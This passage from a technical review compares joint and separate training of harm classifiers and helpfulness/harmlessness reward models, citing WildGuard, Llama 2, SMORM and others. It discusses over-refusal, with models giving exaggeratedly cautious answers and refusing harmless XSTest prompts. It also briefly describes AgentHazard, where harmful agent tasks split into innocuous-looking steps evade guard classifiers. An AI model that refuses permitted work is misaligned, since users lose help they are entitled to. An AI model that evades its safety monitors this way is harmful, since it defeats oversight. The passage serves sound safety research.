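Han, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. They compared it with three single-task models trained on the same data. The F1 scores were:

| Task and test data | Joint training | Single task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
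| Harmful prompts, WildGuard's own test | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Harmful responses, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Harmful responses, WildGuard's own test | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusals, XSTest | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusals, WildGuard's own test | 88.6 | 87.3 |

The differences are small except for harmful responses on public benchmarks, where joint training gained 6 points. More than half of the training items are prompts without a response, including about 9,500 from safety datasets written by annotators. When Han and colleagues removed the annotator-written prompts from the joint training data, the score for harmful responses on those benchmarks fell from 82.4 to 76.4, the single-task level, which suggests that the gain came from these prompts. They have no response to judge, so they must have helped through the shared parameters.

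This fits the theory that a task with fewer labels gains from a related task with more. However, judging a prompt and judging a response are nearly the same task applied to different parts of a conversation, so the result is weaker evidence about whether labels for threats would help a privacy predictor.

Hate speech datasets can test that question more closely because they define hate differently. In *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, Yuan and Rizoiu (2022) fine-tuned one BERT language model with a separate head for each dataset. They trained it on eight of nine datasets and tested it on the ninth, holding out each dataset in turn. To classify texts from the unseen dataset, they either took a majority vote of the existing heads or froze the backbone and trained a new head on the eight training datasets.

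The joint model did better than models trained on any single other dataset in seven of the nine cases. The two exceptions were both Twitter datasets, one labelled for racism and sexism and the other for hateful and offensive posts. Since the joint model learned from eight datasets and each baseline from only one, the gain may come from the larger and more varied training data rather than from the shared backbone with separate heads. A single classifier trained on all eight datasets with one harmful/harmless label would have separated these two explanations.

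*Leveraging Multi-domain, Heterogeneous Data using Deep Multitask Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found that all five of its jointly trained networks beat all five single-task ones. It tested the networks on held-out parts of the datasets they had trained on, so the result does not show that the gain carries over to new sources.

More recent but indirect evidence comes from *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested 19 safety classifiers in eight domains, including social media and human resources. Models that did well in one part of a domain usually did well in the others, but their strengths varied between domains. One would expect this if useful features transfer more within a domain than across domains. Newer versions of the same classifier covered more kinds of risk but did not always improve on common ones. Negative transfer from the added risks could explain this, but successive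 versions can also differ in their training data and pretrained model.

### Badly drawn categories

A predictor can also do badly because its category is poorly defined, in which case training it separately will not help. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on labels from the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Every model failed on one of the seven categories, harmful advice. On the full benchmark, a 4-million-parameter network and Llama Guard 3 itself both had an F1 of about 0.20 for this category, and the models found only about 14% of the cases.

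Most of the missed cases were classified as safe, and many of the others as illicit acts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the problem is the definition of the category, not the size of the model. Advice on how to commit fraud, for example, falls under both advice and fraud. They suggest limiting the category to specialised advice, such as medical, legal or financial, and counting advice on how to commit an act under the category for that act.

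The data labels support this diagnosis. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training data include two categories, and none in the test data do. A model that labels advice about fraud as an illicit act therefore gets no credit if the test label is harmful advice. GuardZoo, by contrast, allows several labels per text.

Still, the failure of all the models does not prove that the category is impossible to learn. The small models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would miss the same cases it does. Its hazard codes cover specialised advice but not the broader kind that da Cruz Filho and colleagues added to the category, so the small models could not learn to recognise that broader kind from its labels. On a benchmark that follows the standard hazard codes, Llama Guard 3's F1 for harmful advice was about twice as high, at 0.416. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also did not check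 their conversion of the benchmarks' labels into the seven categories against human judgment.

Missing training data can produce the same pattern. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps that each look harmless. Given all the steps together, Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters flagged only 15% to 17% of the tasks as unsafe. *AgentHazard* attributes this to the training data because larger models did hardly any better. That result is evidence against a lack of capacity, but it does not show whether the definition or the data is at fault.

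Mismatched definitions also distort comparisons between classifiers. Markov and colleagues' model did better than Perspective API, a service that scores toxic comments, on test data labelled with their own categories. Perspective API did better on comments labelled under the Jigsaw scheme, scoring 0.749 against 0.614 for threats, although the two sets of categories matched only approximately. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports a related problem when a system has to give one safe/unsafe verdict on data with WildGuard's three labels. A response can refuse at first and then provide the harmful content, so a single verdict loses information recorded in the separate labels.

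Yuan and Rizoiu found that classifiers transferred best between hate speech datasets built by the same researchers. This suggests that some apparent differences between harms come from how researchers define them. Before splitting two predictors that seem to interfere, a developer could have one team relabel a sample from both datasets under one set of guidelines. If the predictors then do as well together as apart, the interference came from the labels.

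### Do harms have separate directions?

Before training a harm predictor, researchers can use a language model's features to check whether different harms have anything in common. For a given harm, they often average the model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over similar harmless ones, then take the difference. This gives a direction in feature space that represents the harm.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for each of 11 harm categories and a general direction from prompts in all categories. They used 100 pairs of prompts for each direction, such as a request for help growing cannabis indoors and the same request about tomatoes. They then removed the general part from each category's direction, using the same projection that PCGrad applies to gradients. This leaves a residual at right angles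 to the general direction.

Park and colleagues tested whether the residuals represent harm or only the topic by adding them to the model's activations at the words of harmless instructions and asking the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and for adult content made the model answer yes much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, including malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The categories ranked similarly in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

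These results suggest that harms share a component that a predictor for one harm could learn from another harm's labels, and that some harms also have a component of their own. A malware head might gain more from other harms' data than a hate speech head would, although Park and colleagues did not train any harm predictors to test this.

Adding a residual at one layer also usually made the activations in later layers more similar to the general harm direction. Adding random directions at right angles to the general one had a weaker effect. Two harms can therefore have separate directions at one layer and still affect each other's scores through later layers.

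A harm's direction also changes from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that self-harm directions in neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but the average between the first and last thirds of the network was only 0.14 to 0.38. Two harms that look unrelated at one layer may therefore overlap more at another.

Other evidence points to a strong common component. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) examined 12 models and concluded that the signal for harmful intent is concentrated rather than spread over many directions. With one extraction method, however, a new direction fitted after removing the main one still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. There could therefore also be signals specific to particular harms.

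In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate directions are useful in practice. Their method, CAM-Steer, uses a model's activations to compute a risk score and a safety direction for each of seven harm categories. When the scores are high, it shifts the activations towards the safety directions to make a harmful response less likely. The risk scores distinguished prompts with a given harm from prompts without it with an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the category.

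Replacing the seven scores and directions with a single pooled score and direction lowered the share of harmful prompts that the models handled safely:

| Model | CAM-Steer | Equal mix of the seven directions | One pooled score and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 93.79% | 91.93% | 88.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.71% | 90.07% | 87.93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.50% | 96.19% | 96.21% |

The middle column shows a version that keeps the separate risk scores, which determine when and how strongly to intervene, but mixes the seven directions equally. For Qwen, this version lost 1.86 points, compared with 5.79 for full pooling, so most of the benefit probably came from detecting each harm separately. For Gemma, keeping separate scores made no difference.

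The seven directions also helped slightly with seven harm categories that Wang and colleagues had not used to build them, including animal abuse. Across these categories, the share of prompts that Qwen handled safely rose from 94.07% to 95.57%. The largest gains were 3 points each, for non-violent unethical behaviour and for terrorism and organised crime.

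## Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Many reward models learn from comparisons of which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. A mixed-objective model trained on both gives a single score, with no separate heads for the two aims. The aims often agree, but on a dangerous request the more helpful response is usually the more harmful one.

### Mixed data and model size

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. In one task, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one.

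Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of data that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so adding labels for one aim meant removing labels for the other. Models trained on one aim alone scored well below the roughly 50% accuracy expected by chance on the other, so they had learned to favor responses that were worse by that other aim.

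The two sets of labels don't have to contradict each other, however. Let u be 1 if a response complies with the request and 0 if it refuses, and let z be +1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one. Suppose that a model's score is

a·u + b·z

Both responses to a request have the same z, so the score gap between complying and refusing is always a, and this model scores the same type of response higher for every request. With the score a·z·u, the gap is a·z, so complying scores higher for harmless requests and refusing scores higher for harmful ones. A single score can therefore fit both sets of labels, but only if the backbone combines what the request asks for with what the response does.

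Larger models performed better when trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones and warn against extrapolating from small models.

The conflict also seems specific to these two aims, since adding comparisons of summaries to the helpfulness and harmlessness data did not reduce accuracy on either. Part of the conflict may come from how the crowdworkers labelled harm. Because they picked the more harmful response, the data showed what to avoid but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was enough for a high score, and language models trained on an early version of the data gave exaggeratedly cautious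 responses to any remotely sensitive question.

Mixing also had a small effect on calibration. The score gaps of a model trained only on helpfulness matched the crowdworkers' choices very closely. A model trained on both aims was slightly underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its score gaps implied.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta chose to keep the aims apart. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both initialised from the chat model. The stated reason is that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response. The accuracies on held-out comparisons were:

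| Test data | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own aim, which *Llama 2* tentatively attributes to tension between the two aims. But the comparison includes no model trained to serve both aims, and each model learned partly from data for the other aim. The helpfulness model trained on some of Meta's safety comparisons, and it scored 1.7 points below the safety model on Meta's safety test. About 0.8 of those points come from an extra term in the safety model's loss that taught it to separate safe from unsafe responses. The term also raised the share of unsafe responses that the safety model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. It resembles the classification term in Safe RLHF's cost model.

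Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's training data. It helped most on pairs where both responses were safe, since the better response in those pairs is presumably the more helpful one. Some mixing therefore improved the scores even in a system built to separate helpfulness from safety.

Two scores also need a rule for combining them. Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses, and for any response whose safety score was below 0.15. Everything else received the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test, the threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. The rule specifies when safety should take priority, whereas a single model trained on both objectives has to learn this from its training data.

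### Fifty-four small reward models

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) makes the comparison missing from *Llama 2*. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on the helpful comparisons of Bai and colleagues, on the harmless ones, or on both. They used three sizes of SmolLM2 and three of GPT-2, with three random seeds for each combination of model and training data, for a total of 54 reward models. Training started from pretrained language models and updated every parameter. The mixed models saw all the comparisons that the single-aim models saw, so they had no fewer labels for either aim.

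The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind each model had trained on:

| Backbone | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

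With SmolLM2, the mixed model scores below the average of the two single-aim models, but the gap shrinks from 6.1 points to 4.0 and then 1.0 as size increases. This fits the trend Bai and colleagues found. GPT-2 shows no such trend, although the mixed runs of its largest version varied far more between seeds than the others.

Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness. To measure how much the mixed model keeps of what the single-aim models can do, they define

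retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|

where M, H and S are the sets of test items that the mixed, helpful-only and harmless-only models get right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was as high as 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions, and as low as 0.24 on adversarial tasks in which the worse response looks more helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed training preserves coarse behaviour but loses finer distinctions.

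Retention is a demanding measure because its denominator includes every item that either single-aim model gets right. Suppose one model always prefers compliance and the other always prefers refusal. When a test pair contains a refusal and a compliant response, one model must be right, so the denominator includes every such pair and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy on them. The two single-aim models together would look perfect, although neither can tell when to refuse. A mixed model that guesses at random on pairs would have a retention of about 0.5.

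The low retention on adversarial tasks may have a similar cause. On one of them, the harmless-only model was right 74% of the time and the helpful-only model 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading responses. But on an easy set of ordinary instructions, where the better response also looks better, the harmless-only model was right only 18% of the time and the helpful-only model 87%. A model that gives a higher score to whichever response looks less helpful would produce the same pattern. If the harmless-only model does this, the mixed model lost a mistaken tendency that happened to raise accuracy on the adversarial tests.

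The differences in helpfulness are smaller when measured by plain accuracy. The helpful-only model averaged 51.3% over the 17 tasks, the mixed model 50.3% and the harmless-only model 43.9%. On the eight harmlessness tasks, the harmless-only model averaged 70.8%, the mixed model 60.6% and the helpful-only model 30.5%. Five of those eight tasks always reward refusal and only two always reward a response, so the average favours a model that prefers refusals everywhere.

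The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero than those of the single-aim models, even on items that it ranked correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as weaker calibration, but good calibration requires some shrinkage when accuracy is lower. If a model gave every pair the same score gap, the calibrated gap would be 0.87 at an accuracy of 70.5% but only 0.59 at 64.4%, the accuracies of the smallest SmolLM2 models. Showing that the scores had shrunk too much would require comparing the gaps with how often annotators agreed with them, as Bai and colleagues did. Either way, a change in scale matters when training holds a score below a fixed limit.

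### Neurons that serve both aims

To find where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova examined individual neurons, the units in the middle of each feed-forward block. For each model, they averaged every neuron's activation over texts for the model's own aim and selected the most active 10%. They then set these neurons to zero and retested the model.

Removing the identified neurons lowered the harmless-only model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 13 points and the helpful-only model's accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy less. Removing the identified neurons also often raised accuracy on the opposite aim, so Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that they promote one aim and suppress the other.

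General damage to the score could produce much the same results. The harmless-only model started at 98.7% on one set of requests that it should refuse and 5.8% on one set that it should answer. Removing the neurons lowered the first figure to 71.2% and raised the second to 32.8%. Both moved towards 50%, as they would if the model's preferences had become noisier. The damaged models' scores also clustered nearer to zero. A model that is far below chance can improve just by becoming less consistent, so the gain on the opposite aim is weak evidence of suppression.

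Tanwar and Atanasova next compared the neurons selected in the two single-aim models. About 50% of the neurons in each set were also in the other, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. However, both models started from the same pretrained backbone, and some neurons may be highly active on almost any text. Comparing both sets to the original language model's most active neurons would show how much of the overlap comes from pretraining.

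The mixed model depends heavily on the shared neurons. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons selected for only one aim lowered it by at most 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared set is twice as large as each of the other two, but that is not enough to explain the difference in accuracy loss.

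The final test asked whether the shared neurons do the same job for both aims. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced these neurons' activations in the mixed model with activations from the helpful-only model and, separately, from the harmless-only model. They gave a task +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if the directions were opposite, and 0 if neither had an effect. The averages were:

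| Neurons replaced | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both aims | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Selected for one aim only | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, for comparison | 0.000 | 0.019 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which model the activations came from. The measure is noisy, since the two random baselines differ by 0.375, but the score of −0.500 is well below both. On helpfulness tasks, the score of −0.039 is close to zero. If each of the six backbones contributes one value per task, there are 102 values, and this score corresponds to only about four more disagreements than agreements.

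Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two aims compete for the same neurons, and their test shows that the single-aim models use these neurons for opposite preferences. However, their results cannot separate the effect of shared features from that of conflicting labels, because a mixed-objective model has only one score. Any neuron that responds to a refusal must raise or lower that score. With two heads, the same neuron could raise a harmlessness score and lower a helpfulness score without any change to the backbone.

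### Knowing when to refuse

XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. A good reward model has to handle both, so the table averages the two accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report. It does the same for a similar pair of tasks in RM-Bench, which is only a partly independent check because it also takes prompts from XSTest. The averages were calculated for this report and do not appear in their paper.

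| Task | Harmless only | Helpful only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| XSTest, should respond | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| Average | 52.2% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 97.39% | 8.31% | 83.96% |
| RM-Bench, should respond | 11.56% | 91.72% | 57.84% |
| Average | 54.5% | 50.0% | 70.9% |

A model that always preferred the refusal would average 50% across XSTest's two tasks, and so would one that never did. Both single-aim models score close to this. The mixed model scores about 23 points higher, so mixing the data improved the judgement of when to refuse on these pairs. The models rank in the same order when each of the 404 pairs counts equally, with 154 calling for a refusal and 250 for a response. By that measure, the harmless-only model is right 41% of the time, the helpful-only model 61% and the mixed model 72%.

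This ability also grows with model size. The mixed SmolLM2 models average 68%, 78% and 83% on XSTest, from the smallest to the largest.

The neuron experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing the most active neurons from the harmless-only model leaves its XSTest average at 52%, because a gain on one task offsets the loss on the other. Doing the same to the mixed model lowers its average from 75% to 57%. The mixed model's neurons evidently carry information about when to refuse, which the harmless-only model never had to learn.

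Mixing still lowers accuracy on dangerous requests. On one set of them, the harmless-only model preferred the refusal 95.8% of the time and the mixed model only 41.6%. On Do Not Answer, another set of requests that a model should refuse, the figures were 88.7% and 31.2%. The largest mixed SmolLM2 model did better, at 69.0% and 41.2% on the two sets, but was still far behind its harmless-only counterpart. Neither set includes harmless requests that look dangerous, so the results do not measure how much of the harmless-only model's lead comes from preferring refusals everywhere. The mixed model's low accuracy is a problem either way for a developer who wants to block dangerous responses.

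Two single-aim models could also do better than the mixed one if the right model were used for each request. A perfect switch that used the harmless-only model for harmful requests and the helpful-only model for the rest would average 95% on XSTest. But the switch would have to recognise harmful requests, which is the hard part of the task, so the 20 points between 75% and 95% are an upper limit on what a developer could gain by switching between these two models.

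### A preference head and an attribute head

Another study reached the opposite conclusion about joint training, using two heads and different labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model called SMORM, with a preference head and an attribute head on one backbone. The work appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The preference head gives one overall score and learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The attribute head predicts ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. The joint loss is

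−E[ log σ( w · (f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)) ) ] + E[ |V f(x, y) − a|² ]

where f gives the backbone's features, w holds the weights of the preference head, V those of the attribute head, and a is the list of ratings for a response. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with y₁ as the preferred response, and the second is the squared error of the predicted ratings. The two terms can use different texts.

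For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report models with only a preference head and models with only an attribute head. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, for all tasks and for its safety tasks:

| Backbone and preference data | Tasks | Preference head, alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute head, alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | All | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
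| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | Safety | 66.2 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | All | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Safety | 73.8 | 78.8 | 46.1 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | All | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | Safety | 64.9 | 80.5 | 54.3 | 83.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | All | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs | Safety | 86.7 | 85.9 | 68.6 | 86.4 |

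Joint training raised the overall average in every case. The preference head computes its score from only the features and its own weights, so the ratings could have helped it only through the shared backbone. Its gains were larger with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, which is expected if tasks with fewer labels benefit more from joint training. But the source of the ratings also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pairs.

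The baselines for the preference head are less reliable because Zhang and colleagues took them from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may account for part of the gain. In another experiment, they compared the methods on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The preference head's overall average still rose, from 65.8 to 69.6 with one pair of datasets and from 52.9 to 56.4 with another. But accuracy on safety tasks changed by only 0.9 points, rising from 79.8 to 80.7 in one case and falling from 45.2 to 44.3 in the other. The large safety gains for the preference head in the table may therefore depend a good deal on the choice of baseline.

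The attribute head's gains could come from the additional texts in the preference data. To check this, Zhang and colleagues turned the attribute ratings into preference pairs, so that both heads learned from the same annotations. Joint training still improved how well the average of the attribute head's outputs ranked responses, raising accuracy from 51.3% to 56.8% on one dataset and from 50.0% to 56.3% on the other. Both starting accuracies were at or near chance, so these gains are over models that could hardly rank responses.

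Zhang and colleagues also trained the two kinds of model separately and combined their scores. They used the combined score with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, either to train it by reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several responses, and evaluated the results with a larger reward model. When picking responses, the combination did worse than the separately trained preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did better than both, even when it used only its preference head. For a developer who can train and run two models, this comparison mainly shows that averaging in a bad score is harmful.

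### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first links the preference score p to the average m of the attribute head's outputs. Once both heads have reached their best fit, every response satisfies

m(x, y) ≥ c · p(x, y) − ε

where ε is a constant that does not depend on the response. A response with a high preference score therefore can't have a very low average attribute score, provided that c is positive and ε is small. This is their explanation for why the preference head alone worked about as well as both heads together.

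The constant c has a complicated definition in the paper, but with the formulas that the proof gives for the two heads it simplifies to

c = E[ m(x, y₁) − m(x, y₂) ] / E[ p(x, y₁) − p(x, y₂) ]

where y₁ is again the preferred response. The theorem assumes that the numerator is not negative. In other words, the attribute head must, on average, score preferred responses at least as high as rejected ones. If the average gap is 0.5 for the attribute score and 2 for the preference score, c is 0.25.

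Zhang and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, since a response that people prefer tends to be more correct, coherent and helpful. That is plausible for general quality ratings, but doubtful when the preference data contain harmful requests and annotators prefer refusals, because a refusal may get a low helpfulness rating. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only model ranked the refusal higher in only 11.5% of the XSTest pairs that call for one.

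The assumption can also hold for a dataset as a whole but fail on harmful requests, where it matters most. Suppose that the preferred response scores, on average, 0.5 higher on the attributes for ordinary requests and 0.5 lower for harmful ones. If 30% of the pairs involve harmful requests, the overall gap is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. The theorem then applies, but ε must be large enough to cover the refusals, and the guarantee may be very weak for them. If more than half of the pairs involve harmful requests, the gap is negative. The proof then sets c to zero, and the preference score guarantees nothing about the attributes.

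The proof also assumes fixed features and derives the best head for each set of labels, so two heads on a frozen backbone would satisfy the same inequality. The theorem therefore relates two scores that use the same features, but does not show that joint training improves those features.

According to the second theorem, with enough data both heads have a lower squared error after joint training than after separate training. The argument is that each additional task adds information about the shared parameters, which makes their estimates more precise. In the proof, this added information is a sum of squares, so it is positive whether the tasks' gradients point the same way or in opposite directions, and by this reasoning even a conflicting task would help.

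Experiments show that adding tasks can hurt performance, so the proof must exclude the causes of negative transfer. It assumes that one setting of the backbone is right for every head and that training finds it, apart from sampling error. A backbone that is too small, or whose training stops early, does not meet these conditions. The theorem explains why compatible tasks can help each other, but a developer can't use it to determine whether helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible in a particular model.

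### Why the two studies disagree

The labels are probably the most important difference. Tanwar and Atanasova combined comparisons that often reward opposite responses to the same kind of request. Zhang and colleagues used attributes that mostly describe the overall preference in more detail. Bai and colleagues saw both outcomes in one study, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted but adding summarisation caused no conflict.

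The number of outputs also matters because SMORM's attribute head can weight a feature differently from its preference head, while a mixed-objective model has only one weight for each feature. Heads can share features even when their objectives are negatively correlated, since a head can give a feature a negative weight.

Model size is a third possible cause. Tanwar and Atanasova used backbones with at most 1.7 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues used backbones with 2 to 8 billion. In the SmolLM2 models, most of the mixed model's deficit on held-out comparisons had disappeared by 1.7 billion parameters. That deficit might be negligible at 7 billion, although the remaining deficit on dangerous requests was much larger.

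The studies also compare the shared model with different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compare each head with one model trained on that head's labels. Retention compares the mixed model with whichever of two models is right, which is a much higher standard. In plain accuracy, the mixed models lost about 1 point on helpfulness tasks and 10 points on harmlessness tasks.

Neither study trained separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness on one backbone. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison by Li and colleagues, in which ten heads beat a single score only on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models were right only 64% of the time on those requests. Richer labels may explain why the ten heads did better, but one would also expect this result if combining conflicting aims in one score does more damage than sharing the layers beneath it.

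## Whether separate heads measure separate harms

Ten heads on one backbone give ten scores, but this design doesn't ensure that each score responds only to its own harm. Leakage occurs when a head's score changes with another head's harm while its own harm stays the same. It can make a model block a response for the wrong reason or underestimate how harmful the response is.

### Leakage and co-occurrence

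Let h₁ be the true severity of threats in a response and h₂ the severity of privacy violations. Suppose the threat head outputs h₁ + 0.4·h₂. A response that reveals someone's address without threatening anyone has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the threat head scores it 0.4. If the developer blocks every response that this head scores above 0.3, the developer will block this one as a threat.

Leaks can also be negative. If each head subtracts 0.4 times the other harm, a response with both harms at 1 scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on each head. The two scores add up to 1.2, although the true total is 2.

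A correlation between two heads is not enough to show leakage, because the harms may occur together. Accurate heads for economic crime and white-collar crime, for example, should be correlated because the labels are. If threats and privacy violations are unrelated and vary equally, a leak of 0.4 in the threat head gives the two heads a correlation of 0.37. Two perfect heads would show the same correlation if the harms' true correlation were 0.37. The same leak can also hide a correlation, making the heads look unrelated when the harms' true correlation is −0.4.

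Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then predict a final label from those concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a score that allows for co-occurrence. In the form that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives, the leakage between heads i and j is

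max( 0, ( I(sᵢ; sⱼ) − I(hᵢ; hⱼ) ) / √( H(sᵢ)·H(sⱼ) ) )

where s stands for the heads' scores and h for the true labels. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The score is positive only if the heads reveal more about each other than the true harms do. It would be zero in the example with a true correlation of −0.4, even though the threat head leaks.

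*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found a similar limitation in two older scores that compare predictions with true concepts. Both indicated no leakage in any of the networks tested, even though changing parts of the input that should not have mattered altered the predictions, much more in some networks than in others.

### A test with matched pairs

A more direct test uses pairs of responses that differ in one harm and match in everything else. The leak from harm 2 into head 1 is the average of

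s₁(response with harm 2) − s₁(response without harm 2)

This average is zero for a head that measures only its own harm, however often the two harms occur together. Every head can score the same pairs, so ten sets of pairs, one per harm, are enough to measure all 90 possible leaks among ten heads. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1, each leak estimated from a set of 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.05.

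Pairs that differ in only one attribute are hard to produce. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses so that only one attribute changed, and found that it changed other things too. In one experiment, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the reward rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Someone simply comparing the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

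The solution is to rewrite the review a second time, so that it begins with a vowel again, and compare the two rewrites. Both are spelled correctly and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. As more typos were added in the experiment, the double rewrite still gave estimates near zero, while the simpler methods became less accurate. The correction works if the unwanted changes are the same in both rewrites and affect the score independently of the attribute being tested.

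In real reward models too, comparing average rewards for long and short responses gave a much larger estimated effect of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of this apparent effect may come from other differences between the responses.

A language model may refuse to add a threat to a harmless response, so a developer may have to start from threatening responses and remove the threat. This measures the leak only for responses that originally contained threats, and the leak may differ for others. Some harms also can't be separated. For example, a threat to publish someone's address is also a privacy harm, and removing either the threat or the privacy harm changes the other.

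### Sources of leakage

Leakage can come from the backbone, the labels or the choice of training texts. If the backbone represents two harms with overlapping features, a linear head may be unable to separate the two harms. The shared component that Park and colleagues found makes such overlap likely.

Labels cause leakage if the judge's opinion on one question affects the answer to another. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human raters since 1920. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each meant to damage one aspect of quality, and found a similar problem in language models, which confused the aspects when rating the texts. A head trained on such ratings learns the confusion as if it were part of the harm. Zhang and colleagues even assume in their theory that the label errors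 of the preference head and the attribute heads are positively correlated.

Asking about one criterion at a time is a common precaution, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses it in its main experiments. But a model's answers to separate questions can still share the same mistakes. People also show halo effects, so *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares the halo effect in language models' essay scores with that in trained human raters' scores.

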